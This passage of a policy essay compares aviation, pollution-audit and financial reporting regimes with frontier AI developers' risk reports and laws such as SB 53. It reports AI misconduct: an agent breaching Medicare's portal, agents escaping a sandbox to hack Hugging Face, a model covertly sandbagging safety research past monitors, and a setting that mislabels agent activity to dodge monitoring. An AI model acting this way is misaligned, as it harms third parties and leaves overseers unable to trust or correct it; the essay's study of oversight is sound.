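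A check by Hansen and colleagues weakens the evidence of extra preparation. They repeated their comparison as if the change had happened in October 1990, and newcomers' use of figures in the economic discussion rose by about as much as it did after the real change, although the rise after the false date could easily have been chance. The false date didn't reproduce the increase in figures in the policy discussion or the significant fall in questions and statements.

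To see which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how much other members later took up the topics each member had raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including with Greenspan at the following meeting. The researchers conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. That may be right about how useful the speeches were, but the measure doesn't show whether they were candid. Colleagues may take up a member's well-researched point about inventories even if the member never says that the proposed rate is a mistake.

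Members could also have moved their disagreements outside the meetings. One former governor recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor's office in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues doubt that such talks explain their results, which became stronger when they left out the governors and studied only the regional presidents. Managers at a company could do this much more easily, since they can agree by phone on what to leave out of a report before anyone starts drafting it.

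### From a committee to a company

Publicity did little visible harm to the Fed's prepared statements, and a corporate self-assessment is more like those statements than like the live discussion. The live discussion is closer to a banker's interview with an examiner. If the Fed's experience applies here at all, it supports confidentiality for conversations more than for written reports.

There are good reasons to doubt that the evidence from committees applies well to corporate risk reports. Committee members speak for themselves, and each can gain personally from looking well informed. Dozens of people draft a corporate risk report and lawyers clear it, so no one gains much of a reputation for writing a good section. The drafters should therefore have less incentive to prepare than committee members do, but they may have just as much incentive to avoid trouble.

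The Fed published members' remarks after a five-year delay, when investors had little use for them, so publication affected members mainly through their reputations. If a bank published its ICAAP this year, depositors and investors could react immediately. The Fed's experience is therefore more relevant to proposals for delayed publication than to the OCC's warning about runs.

### Why pilots wouldn't report to the FAA

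Releasing the Fed's transcripts gave them a public audience but no new readers with the authority to punish the speakers. In aviation, by contrast, the authority that could punish people stopped receiving their reports.

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. According to NASA (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

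In spring 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the safety rules for American aviation, started a voluntary program for reporting hazards before they caused accidents. It promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them, and it waived discipline for most violations if someone reported them promptly. But Reynard, who directed the system that replaced the program, recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the aviation community had misgivings about letting the enforcer collect such sensitive information.

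In *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Eisenbraun (1980) traces the distrust partly to an earlier FAA study of near collisions. People in aviation had supplied information for that study and came to believe that the FAA had manipulated or omitted some of the data. Most aviation organizations opposed the 1975 program. It received no reports in its first six months, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. In the same article, Linda Connell, who later ran the program's successor, says the airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive reports.

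### NASA as the reader

NASA, which studied human error in flying and had no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in April 1976. The official explanation, in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), was that a third party would better protect the anonymity of everyone involved and so increase the flow of information.

NASA's staff normally removed names and other identifying details within a day or two, unless they needed to ask the reporter something. They then mailed back the strip of the form with the reporter's name, stamped as proof of filing. The FAA agreed not to seek anyone's identity.

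It also kept the waiver of discipline. If someone filed a report in time, usually within five days, the FAA would not discipline anyone involved in the incident. The waiver did not cover accidents or crimes. The FAA could still punish recklessness, gross negligence or willful misconduct, but only with evidence it had found independently.

Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, counted 1,464 reports in the system's first quarter, or nearly 490 a month. Eisenbraun says that volume rose about tenfold when NASA took over, which would mean the FAA had been getting perhaps 50 a month. That conflicts with AOPA's account of no reports in six months, but the FAA received very few by either account.

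The new recipient is the most obvious explanation for the jump, since the FAA had already offered a waiver in 1975, but there are others. The FAA also sought support from the main aviation organizations, which agreed to recommend the system to their members after some changes, such as keeping airlines' names out of the database. Connell says a senior FAA official insisted on making the immunity "really strong". Pilots may have responded as much to their union's advice or to a better promise of protection as to NASA itself.

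NASA published studies, warnings and, later, a searchable database of selected reports, all without names. The public could read much of what pilots wrote, so secrecy from the public doesn't explain why one system worked and the other failed. Pilots seem to have cared much more about whether the FAA could link a mistake to a person.

### How much did the waiver matter?

The FAA itself had once received useful numbers of reports through a near-miss program it ran from 1968 to 1971, with immunity for people who reported. According to Eisenbraun, the FAA revoked the immunity after about a year, reports fell dramatically, and the agency then abandoned the program. The same agency read the reports throughout, so the threat of punishment, rather than a change in readers, seems to have caused the drop. However, the account comes from congressional testimony by people defending immunity and includes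 no monthly figures.

These two episodes suggest that people will report to an enforcer if they trust its promise of leniency, and that such a promise is much less effective once they have seen the enforcer break one. In Berlin's model, a weak bank needs the same trust before it will confess.

In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. He said that in 1976 and 1977 it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots, while the FAA had completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Aviation groups and Congress objected. One congressman blamed more than a quarter of the lost cases on the FAA's failure to ask NASA about a report within the required 45 days.

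Under a compromise that took effect in July 1979, the waiver covered only the person who filed, not everyone involved, and only if the FAA had not already found that person in violation of its rules. The FAA could now also record a violation, though it would not fine a qualifying reporter or suspend their license. It later limited the condition about past violations to the previous five years.

Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) kept coming in after the waiver was narrowed. By the mid-1990s the system had received more than 297,000 reports, an average of about 1,300 a month. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists 106,087 for 2023, or about 8,800 a month. These totals don't show that narrowing the waiver was harmless, because each person involved in an incident now had to file to be protected, which could raise the count. Volume also depends on how much people fly. It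 fell from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

The contents of the reports are better evidence of candor than the number filed. Reynard found human error in more than 70% of the reports and says that most people who filed them frankly admitted their own mistakes. AOPA says that about 42% of reports have nothing to do with breaking a rule, so a wish to avoid punishment can't explain those. Reynard thought a reporting system might succeed without a waiver of discipline, but not without a promise to keep the reports out of enforcement cases. He ran the system and had an interest in its reputation, but he was also unusually well placed to know what people wrote.

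### What a supervisor could copy

The FAA could be lenient because it didn't have to punish pilots to fix the hazards they reported. If several pilots reported that a runway was slippery, NASA could warn the airport without anyone losing a license. A bank supervisor has a harder choice, because when a bank admits that it has too little capital, fixing the problem means imposing the consequence the bank dislikes, a requirement to increase its capital.

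For other admissions, a supervisor could copy the FAA more closely. If a bank discovers that it has been using a bad model and promptly reports it, the supervisor could require a new model but waive any fine for the old one. The supervisor would have to give the bank the benefit of the doubt about whether the mistake was honest, as the FAA does, and refuse the waiver for deliberate deception.

Anonymity is much harder to provide for corporate self-assessments than for NASA's incident reports. NASA can describe an incident without identifying the crew, because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes. A self-assessment is about one company, and the company's supervisor needs to know which one. Even with the name removed, a reader who knew the industry could often guess which company wrote it, especially if there were only a few large firms.

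A pilot also decides alone whether to confess and is personally protected for doing so. In a company, the employee who knows about the bad model rarely has the final say on the report. A waiver for the company may not help that employee if the manager who chose the model also approves the report.

### What companies tell everyone

In public filings, companies are at least describing their own risks. Since 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required most listed companies to describe their most significant risks in a section of the annual report. Many people draft it, lawyers review it, and anyone can read it, including rivals and people considering a lawsuit.

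Critics of publicity would expect much of what Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) found in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, which used software to study annual reports from 1996 to 2013. They treated wording as boilerplate if it contained phrases common across many companies, and they separately measured how much each company repeated from its own previous report. Boilerplate and repetition both increased over the period, while the text became less specific and harder to read. Risk factors were one of three topics that accounted for virtually all of the growth in length.

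A company's lawyers have a reason to list more risks in a public report, because a warning can help defend the company if investors later sue. Publishing a report can therefore make it longer without making it more candid. If a company warns of everything from earthquakes to the loss of key staff, readers can't tell which risk worries its managers most.

However, *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing more risk disclosed more risk factors and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. Investors' assessments of the companies also reflected these disclosures.

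*The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how specific risk sections were by counting names of people, places and organizations, along with dates, percentages and sums of money, and dividing the total by the section's length. The imaginary home insurer's candid paragraph about hurricanes would score high, with seven dollar amounts in a few lines, while its boilerplate version has none. Share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk sections, and analysts seemed better able to judge those companies' risks.

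The link with share prices doesn't prove that specific wording informed investors, since companies with more news may have more details to give. The count also doesn't distinguish damaging figures from harmless ones. Still, these studies are good evidence that companies disclose something useful about their risks when the public is reading.

Copied wording and generic lists of risks appear in public filings too, so finding them in confidential reports is less surprising. Templates and drafting by committee could produce them whoever the reader is. But the researchers who studied public filings and the supervisors who reviewed confidential reports used different measures, so their results don't show which kind of report is better.

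State insurance commissioners could make a more direct comparison. They hold the confidential ORSA reports of insurers whose parent companies also publish annual reports, and they could run the same count of names, dates and figures on the passages about the same risk in both documents.

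## Who reads AI developers' risk reports, and how candid have they been?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now write risk reports too, assessing the severe risks of their models and how well their safeguards work. They publish some reports and send others to governments in confidence. Comparing the two could eventually provide another test of whether confidentiality makes companies more candid, but so far outsiders can examine only the published reports.

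### What developers must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack on its own, or escaping its developer's control.

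These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce such risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their risk assessments and the results. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks, so they could comply with fairly general text.

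The rules are different for models that developers use internally, often before release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, give the example of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that Anthropic used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. In California, a developer sends a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The law, as reproduced by CounselStack, exempts these assessments from public records requests.

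Legislators originally planned to require developers to publish the internal-use assessments. They made the assessments confidential in September 2025, as part of a package of changes that, according to the committee's analysis, was meant to address opponents' concerns. As with ORSAs, industry objections seem to explain the confidentiality better than any theory that it encourages candor.

| Law or code | What developers publish | What they send to a government office | Status in December 2026 |
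|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Framework, and a transparency report for each new model | Summaries of internal-use assessments, and reports of critical safety incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Reports on internal use and on critical safety incidents | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where needed | Full frameworks and model reports | Applies to companies that signed it |

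New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks and transparency reports that the two states require identical. The main difference is who reads them. In New York, that will be a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises insurers and banks. The office will oversee the law and can write rules under it. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

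In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter sends the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a full report on each model that could pose the most serious risks. The company publishes a summary if outsiders need one to assess or reduce those risks, and it can leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. This arrangement is close to the public report with a confidential annex that Goltsman and Pavlov's theory supports. The AI Office can read both versions, so a developer knows that the office could notice if the public summary were rosier than the full report.

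The recipients also differ in what they can do to a developer. The AI Act lets the Commission restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, so telling the AI Office about a serious problem could hurt the developer. Cal OES is an emergency agency that can't order a developer to stop using a model. It resembles NASA in that respect, but pilots could see NASA turn their reports into warnings and studies. A developer that admits a weakness to Cal OES can expect little punishment or help from the agency, so it has no strong reason to lie or to write a careful report.

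### The confidential filings

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page explains how developers can file reports through a secure portal, but it doesn't describe any reports that Cal OES has received. No authority appears to have published a description of confidential AI filings comparable to the ECB's review of ICAAPs or Singapore's criticisms of ORSAs. A developer that has filed every three months since January should have sent at least three summaries by now, enough for Cal OES to check whether the text changes when the models do.

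California may never publish such a description. From January 2027, Cal OES must report to the governor and legislature every year, but that report covers critical safety incidents, in anonymized and aggregated form. The committee's analysis lists no similar report on the internal-use summaries. According to the analysis, Cal OES must also limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The state could therefore collect them for years without outsiders learning whether they were boilerplate.

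### What should stay out of the public version?

Maheshwari and colleagues propose a standard report on internal model use that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. A developer would write one whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that this use was safe.

The proposed report covers two threats, that the model might misbehave on its own and that an insider might misuse it. For each threat, the developer reports on means, motive and opportunity. With a misbehaving model, means could include its hacking skill, motive could include signs that it pursues goals nobody gave it, and opportunity could include the company systems it can reach without anyone watching. A threat needs all three to cause harm, so a developer could argue that a very capable model is safe because it has no opportunity.

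Maheshwari and colleagues intend the information about insiders mainly for confidential submission to regulators, not for the public summary. The likely reason is security, since a count of how many employees can copy a model, or a description of which of their actions nobody monitors, would help a spy decide whom to recruit.

Charnock and colleagues' reason for confidentiality is the risk to a developer's reputation, which would keep more out of the public version than security concerns alone. For example, if a developer found that its model fakes the results of 3% of its experiments, publishing the finding would embarrass the company but be of little use to a thief. A developer that withheld information only for security would therefore publish it, while one protecting its reputation might send it only to the regulator.

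California gives internal-use reports more secrecy than Maheshwari and colleagues propose, since it requires no public version. Its rule for published documents is stricter. Developers may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but not to avoid embarrassment. They must also describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. However, the rule applies only to what a developer has written down, so a drafter who expects publication can leave out awkward material from the start.

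### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, goes further than California requires and publishes long risk reports that also cover its internal use of models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, devotes more than 60 pages to misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Some of the content is a better indicator of how candid the report is than its length. The growth of risk sections in companies' annual reports suggests that length alone is a poor sign of candor.

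One of Anthropic's main claims is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects most of their behavior. It gives four arguments for this and grades each one separately. It concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, and gives the same grade based on tests of the current ones. Its experiments with deliberately bad training and its review of how it trained these models each support only "somewhat unlikely".

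The conclusion is stated with more confidence than any of the arguments for it, which can be reasonable if the arguments are independent. Suppose a reader starts with even odds, and each argument cuts the odds of misalignment by a factor of three. Four independent arguments would leave odds of 81 to 1 against. If all four depended on the same mistaken assumption, they might be worth no more than one, leaving odds of only 3 to 1 against.

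One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. If so, the current models' good behavior in tests would be weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere, and the same may be true of earlier models. Anthropic grades the arguments separately, so readers can work out this effect for themselves. A company that wanted only to reassure readers would have less reason to grade the arguments separately.

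Anthropic also thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, widespread misalignment that nobody had noticed. This is much more candid than a statement that management considers the risk acceptable.

Other parts are closer to boilerplate. Anthropic warns that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Any frontier developer could write the same. Such warnings become specific only when a developer adds evidence, such as how often its tests underestimated earlier models.

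Terms such as "very unlikely" are also hard to check unless a developer ties them to numbers. A report might say that a model is "very unlikely" to have this kind of misalignment and that the safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work. If those terms mean 1% and 60%, the chance that the model is misaligned in this way and the safeguards fail is 0.4%. If they mean 5% and 55%, the chance is about 2.3%. Two employees could therefore agree on every word of the report while their estimates of the danger differ by more than a factor of five.

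Another sign of candor is that Anthropic's judgments change over time. Its *System Card* (2026), which describes tests of two new versions of Claude released in September, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said that recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The change is unfavorable to the company, but outsiders who had read the disclosures might have expected it, so it reveals less about the company's candor than admitting a problem nobody else could have foreseen.

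In the same card, Anthropic judges that the new model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. This admission may be less damaging than it looks, because Anthropic also describes the safeguards meant to prevent such help, and a dangerous ability may even appeal to some investors. Anthropic's admission that it is less sure its models are under control is probably better evidence of candor, since those investors have less reason to welcome it.

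Anthropic marks at least some of what it removes. The table of contents in its first Risk Report, from February 2026, lists an appendix labeled as redacted. The evaluation nonprofit METR had access to a version with five passages redacted from the public one, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Readers of the public version can see that material is missing but can't tell whether it would help an attacker or only embarrass the company.

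The August report also lists changes to Anthropic's safety policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for when a model counts as able to automate AI research or help develop novel biological and chemical weapons. A company might change a threshold to avoid bad news, much as Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumptions in tests it was failing, or to correct one that measured the wrong thing. Anthropic's readers can at least compare the old and new versions and judge for themselves, while the bank's investors learned of its changes only after it had failed.

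### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published bad news about its internal use of models, the subject that California lets developers report on in confidence. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, then paused access after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI built new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring before letting some staff use it again.

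Outsiders could hardly have known about these failures, so publishing them is decent evidence of candor. But OpenAI published them together with the remedy, and concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", which means releasing models in stages and learning from their use. OpenAI thus admitted that its tests were inadequate while presenting its general approach as right. Both claims may well be true, but the second is much better for the company's public image.

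In the November 2026 report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models did worse on some safety research than on comparable work and didn't tell the people who had assigned the research. The company's monitors mostly missed this, and OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause. AI developers increasingly use their models for safety research, so the finding casts doubt on some of the work meant to make later models safe.

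OpenAI's disclosure is the strongest example of candor among these publications. The problem was hard for outsiders to discover, it reflected badly on both the model and the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could not fully explain it. OpenAI reported that something like the "diffuse sandbagging" Anthropic had discussed as a danger in its August report had actually happened. Anthropic thought its safeguards were likely to prevent a catastrophe from such sandbagging.

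Developers are sometimes candid even in reports the public can read. They may publish bad news because they want a reputation for honesty with researchers, lawmakers or their own staff, or because they expect the news to leak anyway. This fits the two-audience model, in which some readers can keep a firm honest in public.

Public reports contain only what companies are willing to publish, so readers can't tell from them what a confidential version would add. Suppose a developer knows of ten serious weaknesses and publishes four. Readers see four frank admissions and don't know about the other six. In a confidential report to its supervisor, the developer might disclose all ten or only the same four.

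Anthropic publishes an analysis of the risks from its internal use of models, and it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of its assessments on the same subject. Cal OES could test whether confidentiality makes the company more candid by checking whether the summaries include weaknesses that the published analysis leaves out. If the summaries were only a shorter version of the published analysis, confidentiality would not have made Anthropic more candid in that case. Anthropic is unusually open in public, though, so the comparison would be weaker evidence about developers that publish little.

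### The Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The table divides the delay into three parts.

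| Period in 2026 | Days | Who was responsible for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 | OpenAI, which had documented the breach internally by the end of this period |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI, which had documented the breach but had not told the government |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, before the prime minister's office heard |

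OpenAI may have been unaware of the breach for most of the first period. It found the breach in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and even a guarantee of confidentiality can't get a company to report something it doesn't know. But OpenAI might have found the breach some time before August 12, so it was unaware for at most 54 days.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI may have spent some of that time checking what the agent had done, but it could have contacted Services Australia privately at any point, as it eventually did. Having a confidential channel was not enough to make OpenAI report promptly.

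OpenAI eventually emailed an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, describing a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified. OpenAI was fairly specific about what the model had done, including reading parts of internal files and creating a small test file on the server, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But the word "vulnerability" draws attention to the weakness of the government's server more than to the conduct of OpenAI's agent. Services Australia's security team first looked at the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox.

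Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He also told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

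The government also cared about publicity. In the released messages, staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. A supervisor that receives bad news in private gains some control over when the public hears it, and may want that time to fix the problem or prepare its own explanation.

### Incidents below California's threshold

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. If OpenAI discovered the breach on August 12, the same deadline in Australia would have required a report by August 27, two weeks before the email.

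But the Medicare breach probably wouldn't have met California's definition. Losing control of a model, or unauthorized access to the files that make it up, counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm also counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which involves dozens of casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The only category that doesn't require harm covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The legislature had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause harm.

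OpenAI agents broke out of their restricted environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law therefore did not require OpenAI to file an incident report, though the company may have told the state about the attack anyway.

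Duball reported in October, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that California's attorney general had opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about the security of its models and the risks they pose. The subpoena shows that the attorney general wanted more information than he had, but not that OpenAI's confidential summaries were evasive, because those go to another office and he may never have read them.

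The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, concludes that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state has since published recommendations along these lines, which are not yet law. They include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent oversight and the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, according to the governor's press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

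Wider incident reporting would fill the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. The shutdown power could make developers more guarded, because a company could then lose the use of its best model over a confidential admission to the state. California would then be in a position more like a bank supervisor's.

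## Does checking by outsiders make risk reports more candid?

A company has less reason to understate a risk when someone else can check what it wrote. In Berlin's model of bank supervision, for example, the supervisor needed to offer less leniency in return for honesty when an examination was more likely to expose a false claim. A company gains less from a lie that is likely to be exposed, whether the report goes to one official or to everyone, so checking could make even a confidential report more candid.

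A supervisor can check risk reports itself or rely on outsiders, who may have skills that a government office lacks. But the company often chooses and pays these outsiders, so they may tell it what it wants to hear. The best experiment on this problem involved factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat, India, that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the plant and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

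The researchers picked about half the plants at random and changed the audits there for two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, who was paid a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

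The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. They reported paying about $480 per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around $800, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-checked plants in both groups. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit.

| Plants | According to auditors | According to re-checks |
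|---|---|---|
| Hired their own auditor | 85% | 56% |
| Had an assigned auditor | 67% | 62% |

Auditors hired by the plants wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5% for assigned auditors. Both groups sent their reports to the same readers, so the difference in accuracy did not come from who could see the reports.

Many of the false readings were just below the limit. For dust in chimney gases, 73% of the readings from plant-hired auditors fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, so those false readings did not benefit them. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to report a narrow pass than to measure properly. The false readings were therefore partly concealment and partly boilerplate, and the new arrangement reduced both.

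### What the plants did, and why

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors than at comparison plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in wastewater. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

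The dirtiest plants probably responded most to accurate reports because the regulator was most likely to penalize them. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the pollution limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found a plant more than ten times over.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Assigned auditors reported sharply higher pollution at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began. The bonuses probably helped, though something else may have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that the re-checks helped. Audit firms that had recently had a plant re-checked became more accurate at plants where they had not previously expected a re-check.

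Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant it had been assigned than at one that had chosen it, so better auditors don't explain the result. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain it either, because an auditor could take a larger fee and still invent the readings if nobody re-checked them. Re-checks would do less if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would keep bringing in work.

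It isn't obvious how well this carries over to AI. Two teams can measure the dust in a chimney with the same equipment, but competent assessors could honestly disagree about the chance that a model has hidden aims, because no equipment measures it. Also, auditors wrote the Gujarat reports, whereas AI developers write their own. The experiment is therefore good evidence on how to keep a checker honest, but only indirect evidence on how a company writes when it expects an honest checker. The plants' response is encouraging on the second point.

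### Assessors inside AI companies

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested AI models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Developers have therefore begun to host embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees.

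According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR now has such access and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

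A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors. Transluce will spend six weeks on a narrower task, reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

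Sam Altman promised "employee level" access, but OpenAI's pilot is much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but calls the partners credible and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

The table compares these arrangements with the reformed audits in Gujarat.

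| | Gujarat | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Researchers, by lot | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access and scope | Three visits a year to measure listed pollutants | Close to an employee's, for broad risk assessments | Limited to agreed topics |
| Who sees the findings | The plant and the regulator | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions and possible delays |
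| How it can end | The plant could not dismiss the auditor | Anthropic can withdraw access | After a set period, such as six weeks or four months |

The AI assessors see far more of the companies they assess than Gujarat's auditors did, and the public sees more of their findings. But they lack most of the protections that seem to have made the auditors honest. The developer picks them, and no other team appears to re-check a sample of their work. Re-checks would be hard to organize now. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Developers could come closer to Gujarat's re-checks by having two teams separately examine the same question.

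It is also unsettled who should pay the assessors. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding was one part of the Gujarat reform, but it would help less if developers still chose their assessors, because the assessors would want to be chosen again.

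Illinois now requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). A developer there can't simply stop the audits, but if it can pick its own auditor, the arrangement will have the same flaw as Gujarat's before the reform.

### What the first reviews changed

METR reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025. For the review, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Such access lets a reviewer test candor directly by comparing what a company writes with what its staff say.

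The clearest changes came from a different exercise, in which one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 trying to defeat the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the exercise uncovered several previously unknown weaknesses. Changing a single setting, for instance, could mislabel an agent's activity and make it much less likely to be monitored. METR also found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than a day.

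Anthropic can't have been hiding weaknesses it didn't know about, so this is evidence that outsiders can help a company discover weaknesses, but not that they stop it from hiding the ones it already knows about.

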